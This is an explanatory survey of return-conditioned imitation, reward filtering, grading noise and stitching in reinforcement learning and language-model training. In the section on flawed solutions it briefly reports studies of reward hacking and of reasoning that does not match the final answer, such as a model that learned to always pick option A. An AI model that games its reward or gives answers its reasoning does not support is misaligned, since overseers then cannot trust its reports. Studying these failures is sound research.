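Choosing a target is easy with a fixed set of labels, because the user asks for "pass", "nontoxic" or the top group. Free-form feedback leaves more room for error. Luo and colleagues drew their requests from a pool of favorable reviews, some of which praised a response for being concise. The model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised their brevity, and further training made them shorter still. Training also became less stable. After Luo and colleagues removed reviews that mentioned length, responses grew steadily longer instead.

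Numerical scores raise a different problem, because a user can ask for a higher score than any in the training data. On the map of roads from A to G, the best possible return from A is −2. If we ask for −1, the general rule for return-conditioned imitation divides zero by zero. No action is right or wrong under that request, and the model's response to it does not affect the training loss. The guarantee by Brandfonbrener and colleagues does not apply either, even where nothing is random, because it requires the base policy to have a nonzero probability of earning the requested return.

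A neural network still produces an output, but it may either extend the trend it learned from lower scores or behave erratically. Chen and colleagues reported that Decision Transformer could sometimes extrapolate beyond the best recorded episode, as in the video game Seaquest.

Hu and colleagues gave their language model a target score of 5.0, although most of their training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. They considered 5.0 the better choice but published no results for a range of targets. In one example, where a user wanted advice on time management, the model gave a list of practical suggestions at 5.0, replied with a question at 0, and wrote a request for Python code at −5.0. This is consistent with response quality following the target score even outside the range of most training scores, but it is a single example.

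Quark largely avoids the problem because its labels are relative. Some responses are always in the top group, and as the samples improve, the same token stands for a higher reward. Toxicity fell over successive rounds in every group, including the worst. A pass-or-fail verifier also rules out requests above the maximum. A difficulty remains with prompts on which the model has never passed. It has seen the pass label only on other prompts and has to generalise from them, just as a filtered model does.

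Luo and colleagues hope for a more ambitious kind of generalisation, in which a model trained on one response that is correct but clumsy and another that is elegant but wrong could produce a response that is both correct and elegant when prompted for both. They compare this to image generators that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having been trained on such an image. However, their experiments drew the requests from reviews collected during training, so they do not test entirely new kinds of request.

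### When a high target gets in the way

Research on control gives reasons for caution. Online Decision Transformer first trains on recorded trajectories, then acts in the environment with a high target return and trains on the new trajectories too. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, argue that this online training often fails when the target is far above any return in the recordings.

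A problem with a single decision illustrates the failure. The agent picks a number a between −1 and 1. The reward is (a + 1)² if a is at most 0, and 1 − 2a otherwise, so the best choice is 0, with a reward of 1. The recordings contain only choices near −1, which earn about 0, and choices near 1, which earn about −1. Online Decision Transformer never found the peak at 0. It had learned which action goes with a given reward, but improving requires an estimate of how the reward changes when the action changes slightly. A method that estimates the value of each action has this information, and it found the peak quickly.

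Yan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. The bound on the shortfall contains 1/α, where α is the probability that the base policy earns the target return. They show under certain assumptions that, when the possible returns are discrete and the target is at or above the best recorded return, 1/α grows at least as fast as the square of the target. The guarantee therefore weakens rapidly as the target rises. This does not prove that performance falls, because the bound is known to be close to the actual shortfall only in some specially constructed problems.

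Experiments by Yan and colleagues support a narrower conclusion. They added the gradient from TD3, a value-based method, to Online Decision Transformer's usual training. This raised the average final score across 12 simulated locomotion datasets from 55.1 to 88.4. The gains were largest where the recordings came from an agent acting at random, and on one such dataset the score rose from 2.2 to 59.4. With better recordings of a hopping robot, ordinary Online Decision Transformer did slightly better than the combined method. Raising the target gradually did not solve the problem. The high target may therefore matter less than the lack of any signal about which small changes would help.

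Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, found that *hindsight return relabelling*, which Online Decision Transformer uses, is a further obstacle to switching from conditioning to a policy gradient. If an episode conditioned on a return of 100 earns only 20, the method stores it as an example of how to earn 20. This is sensible for supervised learning, since the episode does show how to earn 20.

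PPO and GRPO, however, reuse samples from a slightly older version of the policy. They correct for the difference with *importance sampling*, which weights each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The old probability must be the probability the agent gave the action when it chose it. Suppose the agent takes some action half of the time when the target is 100, but only 1% of the time when the target is 20. If the target is relabelled from 100 to 20, the program divides by 0.01 instead of 0.5, which makes the weight 50 times too large.

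In Luo and Zhu's experiments, GRPO with relabelling improved for a while on the hopping robot and then collapsed, and it learned nothing on a task where a robotic hand opens a door. Training was far more stable without relabelling. On three locomotion datasets from random agents, their version of GRPO averaged 106.7, compared with 82.3 for the combination with TD3 and 20.1 for ordinary Online Decision Transformer. Besides removing relabelling, they also gave credit over short stretches of each trajectory. Their method needed several to tens of times more interaction with the environment than its competitors.

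Quark, ALT and the feedback-conditional policy all relabel in hindsight. They prompt the model with the best label, score the response, and train on it under the label that matches its score. This works with the next-token loss because that loss doesn't use a ratio of old and new probabilities. PPO and GRPO do use one, so a developer who follows such training with either method should keep each response under the label that prompted it, even if the response scored badly.

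## When a high reward was luck

Return-conditioned imitation can copy a bad decision that happened to turn out well. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a one-step gambling game in which the base policy takes each of three actions a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 with probability one half, but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1.

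Suppose a user asks for a return of 1. Among the recorded attempts that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the first gamble. A policy that imitates them earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average, although the safe action always earns 1. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The gambles that lost returned −6 on average, but they are labeled with a different return, so they don't affect what the policy does when the user asks for 1.

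### Outcomes an agent can control

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when this kind of imitation works. With unlimited data, a policy that imitates the trajectories with a certain outcome will always reach that outcome if and only if

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, outcome)

Selecting the trajectories with a given outcome must not change how the environment appears to behave, given the history of all states and actions so far, including the latest action. The gambling game violates this condition because the gamble pays off half of the time in the full data but every time in the trajectories with a return of 1.

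The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Imitation copies the action probabilities of the selected trajectories. If their transition probabilities also match the environment's, the new policy produces these trajectories at the same rates as in the selected set, so it always reaches the outcome. Conversely, if the policy always reaches the outcome, selecting for that outcome removes none of its trajectories and so leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

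An early version of the theorem used only the latest state and action. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample, and the corrected version requires a policy that remembers the whole history. A language model usually does, since the history is in its context. Plain text with a deterministic verifier automatically meets the theorem's condition. A grader that gives different marks to the same text does not meet it, if we count the mark as the final transition.

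The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average over similar trajectories:

1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training favors clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises clusters that help to predict what the environment does next.
2. A second model learns the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average return.

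In the gambling game, each cluster can hold all the attempts that took the same action. Winning and losing bets on the first gamble then get the same label, −2.5, and asking for a return of 1 selects only the safe action.

The group also tested ESPER on two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a near-optimal player, and half from one that always played in that column, relying on that mistake. The other game was a short version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by building a tile worth 128. No strategy can average more than 1 in any of the three games.

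| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful, because the same paper elsewhere reports it as no more than 0.2, and a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. In 2048, the return-conditioned agent did equally well with 5% of the data and with all 5 million steps. On simulated locomotion, where almost nothing is random, ESPER and Decision Transformer did about equally well.

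Yang and colleagues offer a second remedy. In their example, one action always earns 10 and another earns 100 with 1% probability, for an average of 1. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 always selects the second action. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, instead conditions the policy on a learned code that describes the rest of the trajectory. Training penalises any information in the code about future rewards or states that the history does not already provide. At test time, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and conditions the policy on the code with the highest estimate.

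They also point out two weaknesses in ESPER. It merges very different behaviours with the same average return, and it does not account for randomness in the reward itself. The second weakness matters more for language models, where the grader is often the main source of randomness.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Chance does much less damage when the reward is only pass or fail. Recall that an exact round multiplies the probability of each action by Q(s, a)/V(s), where Q is the chance of a pass after the action and V is the average of Q over the base policy's actions. Q already takes into account everything random that might happen later. If the policy makes one choice in this way and then continues like the base policy, its chance of a pass is

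Σ π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a)² / V(s) = V(s) + Var(Q) / V(s)

The left side is the average of Q², divided by V. The right side follows because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the new choice never lowers the chance of a pass. We can then switch the later choices to the new way one at a time. None of these changes lowers the chance of a pass either, so the filtered policy as a whole is at least as good as the base policy. The argument holds however random the environment is.

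This is consistent with the gambling result. If the gambling game gave a reward of 1 for winning exactly 1 and 0 for anything else, the same training would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 0.83. The harm came from the size of the losses, which requesting a return of 1 doesn't take into account.

The gain can be very small, though. Russo gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the base policy picks each half the time, one exact round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the way to the best policy.

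Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which a large gain still falls far short. Suppose one action succeeds 99% of the time but the base policy takes it only 1% of the time, while the other action succeeds 1% of the time and the base policy takes it otherwise. Both contribute equally to the successes, so the filtered policy takes each half of the time. Its success rate jumps from about 2% to 50%, but always taking the good action would give 99%. (A second round would get most of the way there.)

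When a model only generates text, an exact round also corrects the tokens that follow a poor opening. But if the failure comes from outside the model, there may be no later token to correct. Russo writes that a policy that imitates successful trajectories "cannot re-create the luck" that helped them succeed.

### Graded rewards and high cut-offs

Many reward models and rubrics give a score between 0 and 1, and developers then keep only the highest-scoring responses. Training on these responses can lower the model's average score. Suppose a model answers a question either with "unsure", which always earns 0.5, or with a guess, which earns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Before this training, it does each half of the time, averaging 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40. If the filter keeps only responses with a reward of 1, all the training examples are guesses. The trained model always guesses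 and earns 0.30 on average. The filter selected for the chance of a top score, which doubled from 15% to 30%.

Weighting each response by its reward avoids the problem. The "unsure" answers then have a total weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the guesses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The new policy answers "unsure" 62.5% of the time and earns 0.425. Russo explains why this works in general. We can treat each reward as a chance of passing, so that 0.5 means 50%, then randomly pass or fail each response with that chance and keep the ones that pass. On average this gives each response a weight equal to its reward, so the guarantee for pass-or-fail rewards applies.

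However, reward weighting often changes the model only slightly, and its effect depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If every reward in the example were 9 points higher, the two kinds of answer would have average weights of 9.5 and 9.3, and training would change almost nothing.

A cut-off can also do better than weighting. In a simulation by Russo, 99 of 100 actions had an average reward of 0.5, with most rewards close to either 0 or 1. The remaining action earned about 0.9 fairly reliably. A moderately high cut-off favored the reliable action and improved the policy far more than weighting did. With a cut-off close to 1, the erratic actions passed more often than the reliable one, and the average reward fell below the base policy's. So a high cut-off is risky mainly when rewards vary much more for some actions than for others.

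Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, compared the two approaches on language models that ask users clarifying questions. Training on all simulated conversations, weighted by reward, worked better than training on only the highest-scoring ones. They attribute this to the information lost when lower-scoring conversations are discarded. Some of that information may be about luck, since the model doesn't control the user's replies, but the weighted method may also have done better because it had more conversations to learn from.

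### Graders, users and tools

A language model that grades another model's answers, or *judge*, can give different verdicts on identical inputs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 pairs of answers at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. The verdict was the same in all ten runs for 80% of the pairs. For the rest, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts, also at temperature zero. A second run changed the result between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of the prompts.

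In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two smaller OpenAI models 50 times per question at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority. The rate is probably lower for typical training data, because the study deliberately used closely matched pairs of answers. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so some of the disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

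In Yorke's experiment, the overall score changed by only about one point between runs. Errors in individual verdicts mostly cancel out in an average, so a judge can be good enough for a leaderboard and still be a noisy filter. A filter acts on each verdict separately, so each mistaken pass adds a bad example to the training set.

How much this matters depends on the model's success rate. Suppose a judge makes random errors, passing 10% of wrong answers and failing 10% of right ones. On a prompt that the model gets right half of the time, 90% of the passing answers are right. At a success rate of 20%, 69% are right, and at 1%, only 8% are. That is still an improvement on 1%, as the guarantee requires. Tong and colleagues, who used an automatic answer check, sampled until every hard prompt had as many passing answers as an easy one. Doing the same with this judge would fill much of the training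 set with wrong answers.

Noise in numerical scores has a similar effect. Suppose quality and grading error both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then, on average, half of a top response's lead over the others is error, which would disappear if the responses were graded again. If all responses are equally hard to grade, this only weakens the filter. But if the judge's scores are more erratic for some kinds of response, such as bold claims, a high cut-off favors those responses for the same reason it favored the erratic actions in Russo's simulation.

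The best measurements of how grading noise affects training come from policy gradients. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted some of the test results. When they reversed the results for all samples of a prompt together, 20% noise lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average, which was smaller than the uncertainty. Reversing the results of individual samples did more damage. At 10% noise, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. Replacing the tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave 0.871, and a 4-billion-parameter judge gave only 0.704. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs.

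The tolerance for whole-group errors may not carry over to filtering. In GRPO, a group with reversed marks pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction from a correctly marked one, so the errors cancel as long as most groups are marked correctly. Filtering only trains the model to imitate the responses that pass, so if a wrong answer passes, no other example directly pushes the model away from it.

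An agent's user and tools add more randomness. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the same coding agent twice at temperature zero, and 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) ran tasks with simulated users three times and found that two runs agreed on 74% to 92% of the tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that a web agent's success in a single run depends partly on the state of the websites it visits.

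These figures overstate luck, in the strict sense of the part of a reward that the same actions would not reliably earn again, because the agent's actions can also differ between runs, even at temperature zero. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) isolated the chance in grading by grading the same recorded runs three times. The total success rate had a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1 percentage point, similar to the variation between complete reruns. Isolating the environment's share as well would require replaying the same actions and checking whether the result changes.

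A pass-or-fail filter should help a little even when tools are unreliable. On a website that sometimes fails to save a form, for example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time if it checks the saved form and 60% of the time if it doesn't. If the base policy checks in half of its runs, one round of training that exactly matches the distribution of successful runs raises the share that check to 60% and the success rate from 75% to 78%. The other 40% of runs still skip the check because skipping it usually worked.

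### Right answers by wrong reasoning

Another kind of luck persists however many times a prompt is rerun. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s gets the right answer every time, but the same method turns 16/62 into 1/2, which is wrong. Such a method is rewarded again on the same prompt but not on new ones. The guarantee for an exact round does not protect against this, because it covers only the training prompts.

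A high reward can also be luck when a question asks for a fact the model cannot know. If a developer samples 100 guesses at an obscure person's birthday, one may match the answer key. Training on that guess can teach the model that one date, but for other people's birthdays it teaches the model at most to state a date with confidence. If a pass-or-fail verifier always rejects "I don't know", filtering also removes that honest answer from the training data.

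Several groups have measured how often correct answers rest on bad reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a 32-billion-parameter judge model to check mathematics solutions from three models and found flaws in 20% to 40% of those with correct final answers. The flaws were most common on problems the model rarely solved. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found correct answers with flawed reasoning across many models and datasets, and warns that they may limit methods in which a model trains on its own correct answers.

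In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted by hand a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. The most common error was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Other solutions generalised from a few cases or benefited from a numerical coincidence. In a "miracle step", the correct result suddenly appears after reasoning that does not lead to it.

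Some of these miracle steps probably come from memorized answers. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of error. They also tested stronger models on 32 questions, chosen because the small model had used unsound reasoning in every correct answer. Of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 4 had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Both were leading models in 2025, but the questions were unusually prone to this problem, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

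Drawing more samples makes lucky answers a bigger concern. When the small model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 competition, its success rate was 31.2 percentage points lower if a judge also had to accept the reasoning.

### What training on flawed solutions does

Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a policy gradient that rewarded only the final answer, and tracked flawed solutions during training. The model became more accurate, but about 30% of its solutions with correct answers were still flawed. When they counted flawed solutions as failures, the model learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. They conclude that flawed solutions are useful early on, when the model can rarely produce anything better, and harmful later.

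Training on final answers alone can also produce reasoning that does not match the answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained a model on questions with images and found that the share of responses with this mismatch rose from 6% to 19% in the later part of training. In the chess experiments of *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), one model ended up contradicting its analysis in nearly 70% of its predictions. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the training questions was always A. The reward was accurate on every question, but the model learned to choose A, which stopped working once the correct option was in a different position.

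All of these experiments used policy gradients, which usually change a model more than one round of filtering does. Results from supervised training are more reassuring. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) replaced about 10,000 solutions that had wrong final answers with correct ones and found similar performance on general reasoning tasks. Most steps in the wrong solutions were sound, so the model still learned something useful from them. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written solutions with wrong answers can work better than training on correct solutions written by humans. One likely reason is that the model-written solutions are easier for the student model to predict. Its initial loss was 0.55 to 0.59 on those solutions and 0.86 on the human ones.

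*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that training on all 1,000 collected solutions worked better than training on only the 421 that reached the correct answer. Filtering for correct answers removed many of the long attempts at hard problems. It also removed more than half of the data, which could explain some of the difference.

These results suggest that a minority of flawed solutions need not ruin a filtered dataset, but they come from comparing right answers with wrong ones. Measuring how much lucky solutions hurt filtered fine-tuning would require training one model on sound solutions and another on the same number of flawed solutions that reach the same correct answers, then testing both on new problems.

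### Removing luck before training

The most direct remedy for a noisy judge is to grade more than once. With the 10% error rates used above and a success rate of 1%, requiring a response to pass two independent gradings raises the share of right answers in the training set from 8% to 45%, and requiring three raises it to 88%. A developer can save money by regrading only the responses that passed the first time. For closely matched pairs, Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. Averaging also helps with numerical scores. In the bell-curve example, averaging four grades cuts the share of a top response's lead that is due to error from a half to a fifth.

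Repeating a judgment only removes errors that vary between runs, so it won't correct a judge's consistent bias toward long answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with human ratings.

When the luck comes from the environment, the developer has to repeat the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent setups ten times each on a set of software tasks, because a single result is weak evidence of an agent's chance of success on a task. For training, the useful quantity is the average result of a particular decision, such as checking a form, over several runs. This applies ESPER's idea to language models. In the guessing example, the average reward is 0.5 for answering "unsure" and 0.3 for guessing. A filter that keeps the kind of answer with the higher average teaches the model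 to always say "unsure", which earns more than either the cut-off or reward weighting did.

The difficulty is deciding which responses count as the same kind. Havrilla and colleagues avoid this by labeling each step using an average over several continuations from it, but this takes a lot of sampling, and the labels did not work better than ordinary filtering.

It takes less work to check whether separate attempts agree. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favors questions on which the retained attempts give the same final answer, to avoid lucky guesses. If a guess is right 30% of the time, four independent guesses are all right less than 1% of the time, while a method that works 90% of the time is right on all four attempts about two-thirds of the time. But filtering for agreement also excludes hard problems that the model solves properly only occasionally, and it doesn't catch a flawed method that gives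 the same correct answer every time.

Catching flawed methods requires checking the reasoning itself. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, then trained a small model to score solutions against it. Using these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning raised the problem-solving model's success rate over 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%, counting only solutions with accepted reasoning, and cut miracle steps by 71%. Harmless slips became more common, probably because the solutions were longer and more detailed. They also used Gemini to judge the final results, but comparisons with human experts found no sign that this favored the new model.

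Step checkers also make mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that many objected to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. When they rewarded a model for the proportion of correct steps before the first error, it learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest.

A strict checker does less harm than a lenient one, because rejecting a good solution only loses an example, while accepting a bad one trains the model to imitate it. Strict checking works well on easy prompts, where plenty of solutions remain. Hard prompts yield fewer correct answers, and more of those are flawed, so a strict checker may leave nothing to train on.

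## Stitching in text generation and in agent tasks

Good decisions are often spread across several trajectories, none of which is good from start to finish. *Stitching* joins the good parts of these trajectories at a state they share. Value-based methods can do this, but return-conditioned imitation generally cannot, even in a deterministic environment.

### A path that no trajectory contains

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the difficulty with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and trajectories of two steps. The only reward is 1, for taking the good action in s₂. The recordings come from two sources:

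- The first source always starts in s₀ and tosses a coin to choose between going to s₂ and a useless alternative. Whenever it reaches s₂, it takes the bad action, so all its trajectories have a return of 0.
- The second source always starts in s₁, goes to s₂ and takes the good action, so all its trajectories have a return of 1.

Suppose an agent starts in s₀. The best plan is to go to s₂ and take the good action there. No recorded trajectory does this, but the data contains both halves of the plan.

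A value-based method finds the plan by working backwards. In s₂ the good action earned 1 and the bad one 0, so s₂ is worth 1 to an agent that chooses well. Going from s₀ to s₂ is therefore worth 1 too, and the alternative is worth 0. The reward came from trajectories that began in s₁, but the value of s₂ does not depend on how the agent got there.

Return-conditioned imitation uses one label for the whole trajectory, and every trajectory from s₀ has the label 0. If a user asks for a return of 1, the general rule divides zero by zero in s₀. If the user asks for 0, the rule gives each first action a probability of one half, and the agent then takes the bad action in s₂ because that is the action found there in trajectories with a return of 0. (The paper prints s₁ for s₀ in two of these expressions.) Asking for 0 in s₀ and switching to 1 in s₂ would succeed half of the time, but the user would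 have to know in advance where to switch. Top-percent cloning has no data on s₀ if it keeps only the trajectories that earned 1.

A model that reads the whole history, as Decision Transformer does, cannot benefit from the switch, because its input in s₂ still includes the start in s₀, and every recorded trajectory that started there went on to take the bad action.

A neural network might still happen to give the right output for an undefined request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves around a plane with a wall in it and earns a reward in a goal region. Their *stitch-easy* dataset contains trajectories that go upwards from the start and others that go from the left side of the plane to the goal. The *stitch-hard* dataset adds trajectories that go from the start to the right, away from the useful path. They tested Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler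 return-conditioned network that takes only the current state and the target as input.

On stitch-easy, RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. It kept moving upwards, like every trajectory in the data that shared its history. On stitch-hard, RvS also failed, doing no better than top-percent cloning. This suggests that RvS succeeded on stitch-easy because it followed the usual behaviour until it reached a region where the recordings led to the goal, not because it was asked for a high return. The extra trajectories in stitch-hard changed the usual behaviour. One of the two value-based methods also struggled on stitch-hard, so a method that can stitch in principle may still fail in practice.

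### Why plain text has no paths to join

In plain text generation, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Once two responses to a prompt differ, they can never reach the same state, because every later state contains the tokens where they differed. The recorded responses to a prompt therefore form a tree that branches wherever responses first differ.

Suppose responses A and B both pass through some state s, and we stitch the part of A up to s to the part of B from s onwards. B begins with exactly the text in s, which is also the first part of A, so the stitched response is B itself, which was already in the data. The same reasoning applies to any number of parts.

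In its strict form, the stitching problem therefore disappears in text generation. If we assigned a value to every recorded prefix and propagated the values backwards, the best value to reach the prompt would be the score of the best recorded response, which a filter already keeps. Value-based methods also lose the advantage they had in control when successes are rare, because that advantage came from revisiting the same few states. In text, each step leads to a new state, so a table of values contains no estimate for a response nobody has sampled.

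The argument requires the model to see everything it has written. If a program cuts or summarises old text to save space, two different histories can become the same input.

### Stitching as generalisation

A language model can in effect join two responses that never shared a state, because it doesn't store a table of prefixes. For example, "Let w be the width" and "Call the width w" are different states, but nearly any continuation that suits one also suits the other. Suppose the base policy uses both openings, but only the sampled responses with the second reach the right answer, so a filter discards every response with the first. If the trained model treats the two openings alike, it will now continue correctly after either of them.

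*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines stitching in terms of this kind of generalisation, as finding a path between a state and a goal that never occur in the same trajectory. The paper notes that researchers also use the word for other abilities, such as preferring a rare but better path to a common one. Suppose one policy makes all the recorded trips in the west of a maze and another makes all those in the east, and the two areas overlap. The data includes every state and every goal, but no trip that pairs a western start with an eastern goal. Collecting more trips from the same two policies will not produce such a pair. The usual guarantees for supervised learning don't help either, since they assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

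Ghugare and colleagues found that in a popular set of maze benchmarks, most of the start and goal pairs used for testing were already in the training data. Imitation methods could therefore score well on them without stitching. On new maze datasets that required stitching, both Decision Transformer and RvS struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

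Changing the labels did improve generalisation, by up to a factor of 2.5. Ghugare and colleagues took a recorded step towards one goal, found another trajectory that passed close to that goal, and relabelled the step with a goal further along the second trajectory. The step is usually still sensible, because the agent can reach the first goal and carry on from there. Relabelling also helped RvS in a task where each recorded trajectory collected only one of two keys and the user asked for a return that required both. The method needs a measure of which states are close together, which is easy to find for positions in a maze but much harder for half-written proofs.

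Other researchers have tried to add stitching to imitation learning in different ways. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal and trains the policy to maximise it. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) changes how the network represents states internally, without value learning.

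Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) give more reason for optimism in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* They distinguish *exact* stitching, where the recorded parts share a state, from *generalised* stitching, where they do not. Plain text allows only generalised stitching. Their agents moved boxes around a small grid. Some learned values by passing estimates from step to step, and others used *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn from the outcomes of whole trajectories and have no explicit mechanism for stitching.

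In the test of exact stitching, agents trained to move boxes into a neighbouring quarter of the grid had to move them into the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, an agent that passed estimates between steps succeeded almost every time, and the Monte Carlo agents did far worse. With four boxes, even the agent that passed estimates between steps never succeeded. It sometimes moved one box ahead of the others, creating an arrangement it had never seen in training.

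To test generalised stitching, agents were trained on grids where one of three boxes was already in place, then had to move all three. Most agents of both types did well. Using a larger network made more difference than which of the two ways of learning values they used.

It is unclear how far either set of results applies to filtered language models. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents all learned values from fresh experience, so they don't show that imitation generalises in the same way. Ghugare and colleagues did study imitation, but their networks knew only what the maze recordings had taught them. A pretrained language model has already learned that many different wordings mean the same thing, which should make joining them easier. (Combining different skills within one response is a harder matter than recognising a paraphrase.)

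### Agents can reach the same place twice

The strict form of the problem returns when a language model acts on something outside its own text, such as a website, code repository, maze or game board. The model's context still contains its whole history, so its input never repeats. But two different histories can leave a website in the same state, and the effect of a click depends only on that state.

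Suppose an agent has to change a delivery address in an online shop. A developer has recorded 200 runs:

- 100 runs start on the home page. Half of them open the Help page and fail. The other half open the Account page, click "Payments" and fail.
- 100 runs start on an order page. They all open the Account page, click "Addresses" and succeed.

A value-based method that treats the Account page as one state, however the agent got there, gives that page a value of 1. It therefore opens the Account page from the home page, clicks "Addresses", and succeeds every time.

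A filter keeps only the runs from the order page, so the filtered model gets no training on the home page. If its first step there doesn't change, it opens the Account page half of the time. If it then generalises what it learned about the Account page to the different history, it succeeds in 50% of all runs from the home page. If its behaviour depends on the history, as Decision Transformer's did in the simulation, it succeeds in none.

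The developer can fix the 50% case by sampling again. The new successful runs from the home page contain the complete path, and an exact round of filtering on them raises the success rate from that page to 100%. A real model would probably also click "Addresses" sometimes in the first batch, and one such run would be enough to put the whole path in the filtered data. For a language model agent, then, the inability to stitch mostly means that a developer needs more samples. The number needed can still be very large when a task has many stages and a complete success is very rare.

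Value-based methods are also difficult to apply here, because someone has to decide which situations count as the same. Two visits to the Account page may differ in what the shopping basket contains or what the agent has already read. *SWE-Replay* (2026), a method for agents that repair software, groups steps by which files the agent has explored. It uses the groups to choose promising points for resuming old runs, not to train a model. The grouping is approximate, since two agents may open the same files and edit them differently.

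### Tests on games and conversations

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) includes two language tasks built to require stitching. The first is a maze described in text and divided into three parts. Each recorded run stays within one part, so no run leads from a distant start to the goal. In the second, an agent has to carry stale food from the living room to the kitchen fridge. One policy used to record runs moved sensibly in the rooms near the kitchen and at random elsewhere, and another did the opposite.

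They trained GPT-2 models on the recordings in several ways. Filtered cloning imitated only the most successful runs. ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, passes value estimates from step to step. It then uses them to adjust the token probabilities of a cloned model. A Monte Carlo method adjusts the probabilities similarly, but learns its values from the reward that followed in each recorded run. PPO, a policy-gradient method, could also collect new runs. In the table, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average in the recordings and 100 is the maximum.

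| Task | Filtered cloning | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| House navigation | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |

In the maze, an agent loses 1 point for each move that doesn't reach the goal. ILQL lost about 7 points per run, compared with 56 for filtered cloning. But the comparison between ILQL and the Monte Carlo method is more informative about stitching, because both learn values and only ILQL can connect one run to another. The gap between those two methods accounts for about 25 points of ILQL's 31-point lead over filtered cloning in the maze, and about 20 points of its 27-point lead in the house.

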